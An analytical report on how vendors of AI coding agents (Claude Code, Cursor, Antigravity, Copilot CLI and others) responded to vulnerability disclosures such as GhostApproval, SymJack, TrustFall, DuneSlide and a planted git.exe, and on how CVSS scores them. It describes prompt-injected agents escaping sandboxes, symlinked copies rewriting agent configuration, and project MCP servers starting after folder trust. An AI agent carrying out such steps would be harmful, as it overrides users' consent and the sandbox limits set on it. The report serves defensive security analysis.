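Other accounts mostly accept one side's version. ITPro dates the warning to around the time Wiz revealed its findings. The consultant who writes as clinesec accepts Anthropic's date and concludes that its engineers were ahead of the researchers. They may well have been, but the version number in Wiz's report gives reason to doubt that they had finished the work.

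Even if Anthropic's date is right, it doesn't support the argument that users consented. If its engineers decided in early February that users should see a warning about links, they must have thought the ordinary prompt left out something important. Ten days later, the company told Wiz that a user's approval of such a prompt put the problem outside its threat model. Adding the warning doesn't concede that the old prompt was a vulnerability, but it does make it harder to maintain that the old prompt gave users enough information.

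### SymJack: an accurate command with a hidden effect

SymJack, which Adversa AI published on 26 May 2026, is a harder case because the approval prompt contained nothing false. It showed the user the exact command the agent would run, which copied one harmless-looking project file over another. But the destination was a link to the agent's own configuration. If the user approved, the copy changed that configuration, and the attacker's code ran the next time the user started the agent.

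Adversa AI sent the attack to six vendors, and by the end of May none had accepted it as a new vulnerability. Anthropic's triager cited the exclusion for symbolic links. Google classed it as a user attacking themselves. Cursor called the report a duplicate, while acknowledging that it described a different route to a flaw someone else had reported. OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme closed it as a false positive, saying the attack was theoretical and the user had approved the command. xAI and GitHub had not replied.

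Google's phrase doesn't fit the facts very well, because the attacker is the person who wrote the project, not the user. The phrase would describe a developer who deliberately broke their own configuration, which nobody is worried about.

OpenAI's reason deserves more attention. In GhostApproval, the product gave a misleading description of which file it was going to edit, whereas in SymJack it repeated a command word for word. No software can predict everything an arbitrary command will do, since a command can start a program that starts others, so a vendor could reasonably refuse to guarantee that its prompts describe every consequence. The difference between the two prompts might also explain why Google fixed the GhostApproval flaw in Antigravity on 22 May but, according to Adversa AI's report four days later, declined SymJack.

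Unlike an arbitrary command, a plain copy command has a source and a destination that the agent can check before it asks for approval. The user could in principle check them in another window, but an approval prompt isn't much help if the user has to investigate separately before answering it. GitHub's Copilot CLI partly addressed this by warning about links that led outside the project, but it showed the link's name or location rather than the file it pointed to.

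The later change in Claude Code suggests that checking copy commands is practical. Adversa AI compared version 2.1.128 with version 2.1.129, which was out by early May, and found that the newer one displayed warnings the older one lacked. It summed up the outcome as "rejected on paper, and fixed in practice". Its own detailed comparison is less flattering to the fix:

- When the copy would change Claude Code's global configuration, the prompt named the real file and called it sensitive.
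- When it would change the project's list of MCP servers, the warning named the link and not the real file.
- When it would change a private key outside the project, the main question contained no warning. The key's folder appeared only in a second option, which offered to allow access to that folder permanently, so a user who picked the ordinary yes could easily miss it.

On 30 October, Anthropic added an optional setting that makes Claude Code's file tools refuse to write outside the working directories, whatever the user has approved. On 9 November, it extended its path checks to cover copy commands written in a slightly different form. The setting wouldn't stop SymJack by itself, because the attack used a command instead of the file tools and could target configuration inside the project. But an attacker can't get around a refusal by misleading the user, as they can with an approval prompt.

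### TrustFall: what does trusting a folder allow?

If a misleading prompt undermines the second premise, a vendor can still rely on the first. The user vouched for the folder, which contained the malicious link. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, examines how much that approval can cover.

Claude Code normally asks before it starts MCP servers that a project supplies, but the project's own settings can approve them in advance. The user then gets only one question, about trusting the folder. As soon as the user accepts, the servers start outside any sandbox and with the user's full privileges, before the model has done anything. (When the agent runs with no one present, even that question disappears.)

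Adversa AI found that a project could start its own servers in this way in four command-line agents, and compared their trust dialogs.

| Product | Mentions MCP servers? | Lists the project's servers? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative of the four, but the attacker chooses the server's name and can pick something ordinary like "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code for mistakes. Cursor's position in the table is a little uncertain. In the SymJack report three weeks later, Adversa AI wrote that Cursor CLI was the only one of these agents that required the user's approval before accepting a project's servers. That matches the table only if the MCP warning in Cursor's trust dialog counts as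 approval.

Adversa AI tested the other three agents after hearing from Anthropic, and apparently did not report the problem to their makers. It argued that a researcher can disclose "a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention". But a convention exists only because companies follow it, and each could have changed its own dialog before publication.

Anthropic declined the report. Its full reply isn't public, but Adversa AI describes it in an appendix, apparently fairly. By that account, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for all of a project's configuration. It holds that a user who selects "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to everything in that configuration, including the MCP servers, so only code that runs before the dialog crosses the boundary. Anthropic did not respond to Help Net Security's request for comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise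 four AI coding tools*. VentureBeat sees the same reliance on the user's trust decision in several of Anthropic's other refusals.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that the dialog doesn't explain what the user is agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's MCP file could run code and let the user trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. The newer dialog asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

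The last phrase partly answers the complaint, because it mentions running files. Adversa AI objects that "here" suggests the folder, while an MCP server can reach anything the user can. A careful developer would know that a program in one folder can read files in another. But the sentence describes what Claude Code will be able to do, and a developer could reasonably picture an agent that runs the tests when asked. The sentence doesn't suggest that a stranger's program will start as soon as they press Enter.

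### The earlier patches, and one awkward precedent

Adversa AI lists three related flaws that Anthropic had already patched. All of them involved settings that came with a project:

- In October 2025, Anthropic fixed a bug that let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust dialog, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) records in its copy of the notice.
- In January 2026, it stopped projects from redirecting Claude Code's traffic to an attacker, the flaw that could expose a user's API key.
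- In March 2026, it published a fix for a setting that put the user in a permissive mode and silently skipped the trust dialog, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068*.

Adversa AI sees a pattern of patching one setting at a time without reviewing the whole practice of letting a project configure the agent that opens it. This seems sensible as design advice but is weaker as a charge of inconsistency, because in all three cases the harm came before the user had answered, or the user was never asked. Two more flaws that Anthropic accepted fit the same rule. One let code run before the dialog through the package manager Yarn (GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025)), and the other let a hostile project pose as a folder the user had already trusted (GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026)).

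An older advisory is an exception. On 3 September 2025, Anthropic announced a vulnerability that took effect only after the user had approved a folder. The trust dialog then read, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to the notice in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the dialog "did not properly document" that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic wrote that this "may not have been clear to a user" and changed the wording. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 8.7 out of 10 (High).

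Anthropic once treated an unclear dialog as a serious vulnerability in itself, so it can no longer argue that a user's approval counts regardless of what the dialog said. It can still distinguish TrustFall, because the current dialog mentions executing files and the 2025 dialog did not. But that distinction depends on whether the current wording is clear enough, which is the question Adversa AI wanted to debate.

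Claude Code's treatment of another setting raises a similar problem. Adversa AI found that when a project asks for the mode in which the agent stops requesting approval, Claude Code displays a second warning in red after the trust dialog, with "No, exit" preselected. It shows no such warning when a project approves its own MCP servers. Anthropic explained that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence for one, not evidence that the other lacks a boundary.

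That account of extra layers is fair, since a vendor may add one in some places and not in others. Still, if trusting the folder meant consenting to all of the project's configuration, the user would already have agreed to what the red warning covers before seeing it. Somebody at Anthropic evidently thought that users who trust a folder might not expect what it covers, and those users might not expect a stranger's program to start either.

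### At what point does consent fail?

The cases form a ladder, from a user who has the relevant facts to one who never gets a question.

| What the user gets | Example | Vendors' responses |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate prompt | Claude Code 2.1.129, for changes to its global configuration | No dispute |
| A vague prompt | Claude Code's folder trust dialog in TrustFall | Anthropic declined |
| A misleading prompt | Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity in GhostApproval | Cursor and Google fixed it; Anthropic declined |
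| A prompt after the write | Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf | Amazon fixed it; Cognition only acknowledged receipt |
| No prompt | Augment | Augment considers it expected |

Augment read a file of credentials outside the workspace and wrote to sensitive files without asking the user, so the second premise is false here. Augment may have other reasons to call this behavior expected, but it can't cite the user's approval of the write. Anthropic itself accepts cases like this as vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw in which Claude Code followed a link out of the sandbox and wrote to the link's target "without prompting the user for confirmation". Anthropic fixed the flaw and published an advisory.

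Asking for approval after the write is not much better. A user who clicks Accept in Windsurf arguably endorses a change the agent has already made, but they didn't authorise it. Clicking Reject may be too late if the attacker has already used the new access. The writer at clinesec calls a dialog that appears after the write "an apology". Buttons like these work well for reviewing ordinary edits, where undoing a bad change puts everything back as it was.

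A user who approves a misleading prompt hasn't consented to what the agent then does, because the user approved a different action. Reading every word of the GhostApproval prompt wouldn't have helped much, because it gave the wrong file name even though the vendor had access to the right one.

When a prompt is vague, the answer depends on how a reasonable person would understand it. Someone who trusts a folder after reading that its files may be executed has agreed to some risk from those files. It is less clear whether they have agreed to a program that starts at once and can read their other projects, so the user may or may not be responsible in the TrustFall case. By Anthropic's own account, the September 2025 dialog, which didn't mention execution, failed this test.

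Anthropic's decisions therefore don't follow the ladder. It has accepted reports of flaws where the user got no prompt, where code ran before the user answered, and where the prompt was too vague. It rejected GhostApproval, where the prompt was misleading and so gave the user less reliable information than the vague one. Most likely, Anthropic asks whether a step in its process was missing, and counts a misleading prompt as a step.

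SymJack falls between vague and misleading, because the command was accurate but gave a false impression. For copy commands, the agent can easily look up the destination, so it makes sense to hold the vendor responsible for displaying it. The vendor can't do this for a command that starts a long script, and to be honest with the user, it would have to state in the prompt that nobody has checked what the script does.

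A developer who runs an agent in an unknown project with valuable credentials on the same machine may still have been careless, and the vendor may also have shipped a bad prompt. The user's share of the blame doesn't have to reduce the vendor's, although the phrase "the user's responsibility" suggests that it does. A bug bounty programme has to decide whether the product should change, which it can do without settling who was careless, and users' carelessness is often a reason to change it.

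### Other tools that run a project's code

Vendors can fairly point out that developers accepted this sort of risk long before coding agents existed. Code editors show a similar prompt about trusting a workspace, and build tools run whatever commands a project's files specify. In the Yarn flaw, Claude Code only checked Yarn's version number, and that was enough to run code supplied by the project. If a developer is about to install and build a hostile project anyway, TrustFall adds little to the danger, and it would be odd to hold an agent to a standard that the package manager doesn't meet.

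This reply works best for people who have already decided to run the project. But as Help Net Security notes, the old convention was to look at what's inside before running it. A growing number of developers look by opening the folder in an agent and asking what the project does. They would be accepting the trust dialog to find out whether they should trust the project. An editor can offer a restricted mode for reading unfamiliar code. Claude Code's old dialog had a similar option, which let users trust a folder with its MCP servers turned off, but Anthropic removed it.

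Companies can restore some of this protection with a central administrator setting that stops projects from approving their own MCP servers. A project's files can't override it. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI told Help Net Security that his firm had rarely seen anyone use the setting, and that the options are hard to understand, "especially for vibe coders", people who build software mainly by describing it to an AI. Polyakov sells security services, which may bias him, but probably few individual developers have found the setting.

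### Would more prompts help?

The other good reply is that people tire of prompts, and each additional one makes them pay less attention to the rest. Anthropic reports that about six in seven of its paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, rising to about 19 in 20 late in a long session.

These figures are evidence against only some of the proposed remedies. Adversa AI wants a separate dialog for MCP servers and individual approval for each new server, which would mean more prompts for everyone who uses legitimate projects. Preselecting "No" might make people pause, but the effect probably wouldn't last if they saw the dialog several times a day. Wiz's main proposals are to resolve the link before asking, to warn if the real file is outside the workspace, and to write nothing until the user has answered. The first and third add no prompts where a product already has one, so fatigue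 doesn't justify showing the wrong file name in an existing prompt.

But the same figures also show that accurate prompts are a poor defence on their own. In Anthropic's test the dangerous command was visible, and most people still approved it. If Claude Code had named the right file in GhostApproval, many users would presumably have approved that too. An accurate prompt is necessary for consent and would have given them a fair chance to refuse, which matters for deciding who is responsible, but their machines would have been no safer.

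Anthropic has responded mainly by making Claude Code ask for approval less often. In April 2026 it added a feature that looks through past sessions for common, harmless requests and suggests a list of actions to allow without asking, and it stopped Claude Code from prompting for some commands that only read files. A setting introduced in November makes Claude Code deny actions it would otherwise ask about. Anthropic also seems to accept the point about informed approval in narrower cases. Since 30 October, Claude Code has not let users approve an action from its list of blocked actions if they can't read the whole request, even if that is only because the terminal window is too short.

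The largest change is auto mode, whose classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests. The second premise also fails in auto mode, because users can't have approved an action they never saw. When Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got through auto mode, Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. By his paraphrase, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic also said that auto mode is a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee". If neither the classifier's decision nor the user's click guarantees security, the vendor can only argue that the user is responsible for choosing auto mode, but it has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August.

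## Why are some rejected reports later fixed?

Claude Code began warning users about symbolic links around the time Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report, though Anthropic says the warning was unrelated to the report. Cursor reversed itself more clearly on two sandbox flaws. It rejected the reports in February 2026, fixed both flaws by April and later accepted a critical rating for them. Cursor also rejected a report about how its editor finds another program on Windows. It fixed that flaw after about seven months, but still maintained in July that the report was out of scope.

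### DuneSlide: rejected in February, fixed in April

By default, Cursor 2 ran the agent's terminal commands inside a sandbox without asking the user first. In *DuneSlide*, Ravia (2026) describes two ways his team at the security company Cato Networks found to escape that sandbox.

The sandbox let a command write to the folder it ran in, and the agent could choose that folder, so an agent under an attacker's influence could choose one outside the workspace. OpenAI had fixed much the same mistake in Codex five months earlier. Cursor also checked for symbolic links by trying to work out where a path really led before writing to a file. When this check failed, Cursor treated the file as inside the workspace, and an attacker could make the check fail.

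Either flaw let the agent overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, after which the agent's commands ran with the user's full privileges. The attack required only an ordinary user request that led the agent to the attacker's text, for example in a web search result or in data from an MCP server.

Cato reported both flaws on 19 February. Cursor rejected them four days later because its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers. Ravia objects that Cursor applied this exclusion even to standard servers, such as the official one for Linear, a project-tracking service. A company's agent can receive hostile text even through a trustworthy server, because strangers or careless colleagues can write in the tool it connects to.

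On 26 February, Cato wrote directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws. They received CVEs in June and severity scores of 9.8 out of 10. Intruder, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, also lists a 9.3 for the link flaw under a newer version of the scoring formula.

Cursor's first answer was about where the malicious text came from. That is a strange way to judge a sandbox, which should confine the agent's commands no matter who influenced them. The later CVE entries focus on the agent instead. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes what "a malicious agent" could do and does not mention MCP servers, and the description of the other flaw on Rapid7's site uses the same phrase. Cursor could agree that a manipulated agent should stay inside the workspace and still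 decline responsibility for what an MCP server sends.

The account of the rejection comes from Cato, which sells security products, but the CVE entries confirm the flaws and the version that fixed them.

### Why did Wiz have an easier time?

Wiz's GhostApproval report to Cursor received the same identifier, CVE-2026-50549, as the link flaw Cato reported. Yet Wiz lists Cursor among the vendors that fixed the problem promptly and mentions no rejection.

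| Date in 2026 | Cato | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Reports both flaws | |
| 23 February | Cursor rejects the reports | |
| 26 February | Escalates, and Cursor's security team reopens them | |
| 27 February | | Reports the link flaw |
| 2 March | | Cursor acknowledges the report |
| 1 April | Cursor confirms that 3.0 will fix the folder flaw | |
| 1 June | Cursor confirms that 3.0 also fixed the link flaw | |
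| 5 June | CVEs for both flaws | CVE for the link flaw |

One difference is that Wiz's attack started with a hostile project and a misleading edit that the user accepted, so Cursor's objection about MCP servers did not apply. But Cursor said in July that customers are also responsible for the repositories they open, which would have been an equally good reason to reject Wiz's report. If anything, Wiz's attack was easier to dismiss, because the user had to accept an edit, whereas Cato's needed no approval.

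Timing may explain more, because Wiz sent its report one day after Cato had got through to the security team. When Cursor acknowledged Wiz's report, engineers were probably already looking at the same part of the code, so Wiz may have benefited from Cato's complaint. Or Wiz may have reached a better-informed reader or written a clearer report.

Cursor also released the fix sooner than Wiz's timeline suggests. Wiz dates the release to 5 June but names 3.0 as the fixed version, and according to Ravia, 3.0 came out on 2 April. So the fix took about five weeks from Wiz's report, not 14. The public CVE entry did not appear until 25 June, so anyone who had put off updating went without that warning for 12 weeks after 3.0 came out.

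### Seven months with the git.exe report

Git is the program most developers use to track changes to their code. When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the project itself. If a hostile project contained a program named git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking and kept running it while the project stayed open. The attack did not involve a language model, so this was an ordinary bug in a product that includes an agent.

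Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, published the flaw before it knew of any fix. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives this history:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's security address |
| 13 January 2026 | Having heard nothing, it asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| 15 January | Cursor's security chief explains that an automated system failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private HackerOne programme; Mindgard submits its report there |
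| 16 January | The report closes as Informative and out of scope; Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times, once by writing to the security chief, and gets none |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes full details |

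Cursor was handling other reports in the meantime. The Hacker News, a security news site, reviewed Cursor's 33 advisories and found one, published on 13 February, for a different flaw involving Git. Mindgard's first unanswered request came three days later. Cursor also fixed DuneSlide during this period. Mindgard wonders whether bug bounty programmes are overloaded, or whether SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor had distracted the company. Both are possible, and an overloaded team might handle some reports and lose others, but Mindgard has no direct evidence for either explanation.

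Mindgard's claim that the flaw was still present was also based on an older version of Cursor. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that the last version the firm had tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April. Cursor had reached version 3.11 by the time Mindgard published.

### Cursor's shared-responsibility argument

Cursor responded on its user forum on 15 July in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. It described a "shared responsibility model", in which customers choose the repositories, prompts, MCP servers, rules and tools they bring in, and Cursor gives them controls for managing that trust. Cursor said that flaws that depend on a malicious input already being present "generally fall outside the scope" of its bug bounty programme. It also apologised for leaving Mindgard without an answer.

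In its statement, Cursor called the practical risk limited. The flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder with a harmful program of a specific name at its top level. For customers who work with potentially malicious projects, Cursor recommended Workspace Trust, its version of folder trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. A company can enforce the setting on all its machines.

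Some of this is reasonable, since a bounty programme has to limit what it pays for and the flaw didn't affect Mac or Linux users. But needing an exact file name doesn't limit the attack much, because the attacker names the file and the user only has to open the project.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that users can share responsibility only if the software shows them the decision they are supposed to make. Developers often open a project to find out what is in it, and Cursor didn't tell them that opening the folder would run the program.

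Mindgard also points out that Workspace Trust was off by default. Cursor already knew this, because The Hacker News (2025) had reported it ten months earlier, when the security firm Oasis Security showed that the default let a project start tasks as soon as someone opened the project. Turning the setting on has a drawback, because the restricted mode disables the AI features, which are the main reason to use Cursor.

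Neither Mindgard nor Cursor had shown publicly that Workspace Trust stopped this attack. Mindgard complains that Cursor had not demonstrated it, but Mindgard could have turned the setting on and tested it. The Hacker News notes that whether the setting worked depends on whether Cursor looked for Git before or after it checked for trust.

Mindgard's best argument is that other makers of developer tools had already treated this kind of bug as theirs to fix. Git Credential Manager Core, which stores passwords for Git, had such a bug in 2020, and its developers issued a CVE and a patch. Mindgard lists similar fixes in GitPython, Git LFS and two graphical programs that come with Git for Windows. The standard fix is to run Git only from a trusted location. Garraghan told The Hacker News that VS Code, the Microsoft editor Cursor is based on, does not behave this way, and that Cursor had introduced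 the problem itself.

These precedents undermine the idea that the flaw was part of the unavoidable risk of giving an agent untrusted material, though they don't oblige Cursor to pay a bounty. Cursor's model makes more sense for prompt injection, which nobody can fully prevent, than for a bug that other developers had fixed years before.

Cursor hadn't applied the model consistently either. In 2025, it accepted a report that opening a project could start an attacker's MCP server, according to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026). That attack also depended on a hostile project, but the flaw received a CVE and a severity score of 8.8.

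### When did Cursor fix the git.exe flaw?

The published accounts disagree about when Cursor fixed the flaw. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a Cursor spokesperson telling the trade publication Dark Reading that "we are addressing this", which sounds like work in progress. The forum statement of 15 July didn't promise any change. But other press reports quoted Cursor as saying it had addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, also wrote on 28 July that the patch came just before the disclosure.

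The confusion affected at least one customer. In a forum thread titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, the customer wrote that their security team had paused the use of Cursor and would not accept press articles as proof of a fix. In the customer's own tests, a recent version of Cursor no longer seemed to run the planted program, even with Workspace Trust off. The customer asked whether Cursor had changed the code or was relying on Workspace Trust.

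In August, Cursor added to its statement that the editor now located Git by a verified full path and rejected any copy inside the open folder. It advised users to update to version 3.13.25 or later. In the customer's thread, Cursor confirmed that this change was separate from Workspace Trust and called the criticism of its communication "fair feedback". By then, an outside organisation had assigned the flaw a CVE.

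If Cursor had shipped the fix on 13 July, it would probably have said so in the statement it wrote two days later to defend itself. Perhaps the engineers had finished the change but not released it, or whoever wrote the statement didn't know about it. "Addressed" might also have meant only that somebody had dealt with the report.

### What made Cursor change the code?

The first person to read the DuneSlide reports may have rejected them by mistake. The security team reopened them soon after Cato contacted it, and Cato's timeline mentions the severity of the flaws but no new evidence. The first reader may have seen "MCP server" and applied a rule for hostile servers without noticing that the sandbox had failed.

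This explanation works less well for git.exe. HackerOne corrected the first closure on the same day, but Cursor itself reviewed the report and still called it out of scope in July. In the meantime, Cursor had rejected a similar report, which Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber describe in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*. Cursor's command-line agent on Windows could also run a program that an attacker had planted in the project. Cursor closed the report as Informative on 18 February, saying such findings "lack an attack vector", although the researchers had described one in which injected text got the agent to create the malicious program. They sent a rebuttal and received no answer, and the flaw was still there when they published in June.

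The people sorting reports sent to Cursor were probably following a policy of excluding attacks that begin with hostile material in the user's project or tools. Such a policy quickly filters out many weak reports, but it also rejects reports of real failures in a sandbox or trust check, because almost every attack on a coding agent begins with hostile material.

Escalation to engineers is the best-supported cause in the DuneSlide case. Cato messaged the security team between the rejection and the reopening, and the fixes followed five weeks later. Publicity can't have prompted the fixes, since Cato published on 1 July, three months after version 3.0, although any vendor knows that a researcher may eventually publish. But escalation alone was not enough for Mindgard. Cursor's security chief answered Mindgard's email in January, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and passed on the details. A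 senior contact may help only if that person gives the problem to someone who can fix it.

The timing of the git.exe fix suggests that publicity prompted it. Cursor made no change that Mindgard knew of for months, then apparently fixed the flaw either a day before the disclosure or within weeks after it. If the fix came a day before, press coverage can't have caused it, but the threat of coverage could have, provided HackerOne had passed on Mindgard's warning of 1 June. Customers could have had an influence too. The customer in the forum thread can't have caused the fix, which was apparently already in the version they tested, but may well have helped to get a public explanation of it.

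It's also possible that Cursor changed the code because doing so was easy. The remedy was well known, and fixing the flaw may have seemed simpler than arguing about it. But the same remedy was available in January, so an easy fix doesn't explain why Cursor waited until July. (Outsiders may also underestimate the work, since developers install Git in many different places and a stricter search could fail to find it.)

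A report from the security firm Manifold gives better evidence that a vendor can fix a flaw quickly without accepting the report about it. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a separate copy of a project, and it ran a setup command from the project before asking whether the user trusted the project. According to Mascellino, Manifold reported this on 20 July 2026 and Cursor released a fix three days later, before Manifold published on 10 August. Six days after the fix, Cursor closed the report as Informative and published no advisory.

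According to Manifold, Cursor rejected the report because the victim had to open a hostile project and the report had not shown a way around workspace trust. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fix, which made the setup command run after the trust question instead of before it. Whoever closed the report may have tried the attack on the fixed version, where it no longer worked. Manifold says the command still ran outside the sandbox after the fix, even for users who had turned the sandbox on, so Cursor may have made only the easier of two repairs. Cursor was also being criticised over git.exe that week, which might have made its engineers act faster than usual.

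A vendor can fix a flaw it has rejected through a change it makes for its own reasons, as Anthropic says happened with Claude Code's warning. The timing of the DuneSlide fixes is weak evidence of the same thing. On 1 April, Cursor told Cato that version 3.0 would fix the folder flaw, but it did not confirm the link fix until two months after the release. The link fix may have come from Wiz's report or from a general rewrite, and somebody may have matched it to Cato's report only later. Unrelated work is a less likely explanation for the git.exe fix, because the August note describes a change that rejects exactly the kind of file Mindgard had planted.

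Anyone with the old installers could narrow this down by finding the first release after 3.2.16 that did not run a harmless program planted under Git's name. A release from May would make an unannounced routine fix more likely, while one from mid-July or later would strengthen the case that publicity led to the fix. Only Cursor's internal records could show whether Mindgard's warning, the press or Cursor's own engineers prompted the work.

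## How is severity decided, and why do the scores differ?

Cursor said the git.exe flaw posed limited practical risk. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the flaw's CVE identifier, scored it 8.8 out of 10. Both could be right, because the standard formula measures how much damage an attack could do and how easy it is to carry out, but not how many people are exposed or whether anyone is attempting it. Analysts also disagree about what values to enter into the formula, and some values are unusually hard to choose when the flaw is in a coding agent.

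### How the formula works

FIRST, a US non-profit organisation for security incident response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which includes a formula for scoring a flaw's severity. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw. Seven of the answers stand for fixed numbers, and the eighth, about scope, determines which of two versions of the formula applies.

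| Input | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Must someone other than the attacker do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
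| Scope | Does the damage reach something that a different security mechanism protects? | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three inputs) | How much can the attacker read, alter or put out of action? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the calculation has three steps:

1. Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
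2. Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
3. Score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The CVE Program's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) lists VulnCheck's inputs for the git.exe flaw as a network attack, low complexity, no privileges, user interaction required, unchanged scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44), or about 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. They add up to 8.71, and rounding up to the next tenth gives a score of 8.8.

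Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each answer.

| Inputs | Sum before rounding up | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8.71 | 8.8 | High |
| No user interaction | 9.76 | 9.8 | Critical |
| High attack complexity | 7.49 | 7.5 | High |
| Local attack | 7.71 | 7.8 | High |

CVSS rates a flaw High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. If a flaw lets an outsider with no prior access take full control of a developer's account, it scores at least 7.0 even when an analyst rates the attack as local, highly complex and dependent on the user. A vendor that accepts this description of a flaw therefore can't use CVSS to argue it below High by stressing how hard the attack is, unless the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

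The formula's constants are less precise than they look. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then adjusted the formula with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until it roughly reproduced that sorting. They accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw that the experts would rate High can score from 6.6 to 9.3. A difference of a few tenths therefore means very little, even when it moves a flaw into a different severity level.

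FIRST also warns that the score measures severity, not risk. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* says a base score needs to be combined with information about exposure and threats. A company can use optional inputs to adjust the score for its own circumstances, for example if its developers run agents only on machines without valuable credentials. But organisations usually publish only the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case.

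Cursor commented that the git.exe flaw affected only Windows users. This doesn't contradict the flaw's base score of 8.8, because the base score doesn't depend on what share of a product's users are affected.

### Does typing a request count as user interaction?

According to the description in the CVE record for the git.exe flaw, Cursor runs the planted program "without any user interaction", but the inputs to the severity score in the same record list user interaction as required. Presumably, the description covers only what happens after the developer opens the project, while the score counts opening it as user interaction. This choice changes the score by a full point and determines whether the flaw is rated High or Critical.

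GitHub's input for user interaction is the opposite for one of the two DuneSlide flaws, in which the agent could choose a folder outside the workspace. The CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) lists no user interaction, although its description says "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". In effect, typing a request to the agent did not count as interaction in this record, even though opening a project did in the other.

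FIRST's definition supports the stricter reading. FIRST says user interaction is required if a user must act before the attack can succeed, and it also counts actions by a "user-initiated process", which describes a working coding agent well. On that reading, the DuneSlide flaw would score 8.8 under version 3.1, compared with 9.8 for the same inputs without user interaction.

There is a decent argument against counting a developer's request to an agent as user interaction. Developers type such requests all day, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to do anything unusual, and the request need not be related to the attack. If every ordinary use of a program counted as interaction, hardly any flaw in a desktop program could be scored without it, and the user-interaction input would no longer separate attacks that need a careless click from those that need only normal use.

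### What does CVSS 4.0 change?

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) partly addresses this problem by dividing user interaction into two kinds. Passive interaction is involuntary and doesn't require the user to get around any protection. One of FIRST's examples is running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the system, which is almost exactly the git.exe attack. Active interaction is a specific, conscious step, such as accepting a prompt or a security warning.

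By that example, GhostApproval in Claude Code would count as active, because the user accepted a prompt. But the prompt showed the wrong file name, and CVSS has no input for whether a prompt was accurate. The flaw therefore gets the same value as one where the user approved the change despite a clear warning.

Version 4.0 also replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. It adds an input for attack requirements, which are conditions in how a product runs that the attack needs to work. Scores now come from a lookup table instead of the simple formula.

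Three of Cursor's flaws are easy to compare because their published CVSS 4.0 inputs differ only in attack vector or user interaction. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) describes the third, which let a project's settings run commands when the agent finished a turn.

| Inputs, otherwise identical | Score under 3.1 | Score under 4.0 | Flaw with these 4.0 inputs |
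|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no user interaction | 9.8 | 9.3 | DuneSlide folder flaw |
| Network, user interaction (passive in 4.0) | 8.8 | 8.7 | Planted git.exe |
| Local, user interaction (passive in 4.0) | 7.8 | 8.5 | Hook configuration |

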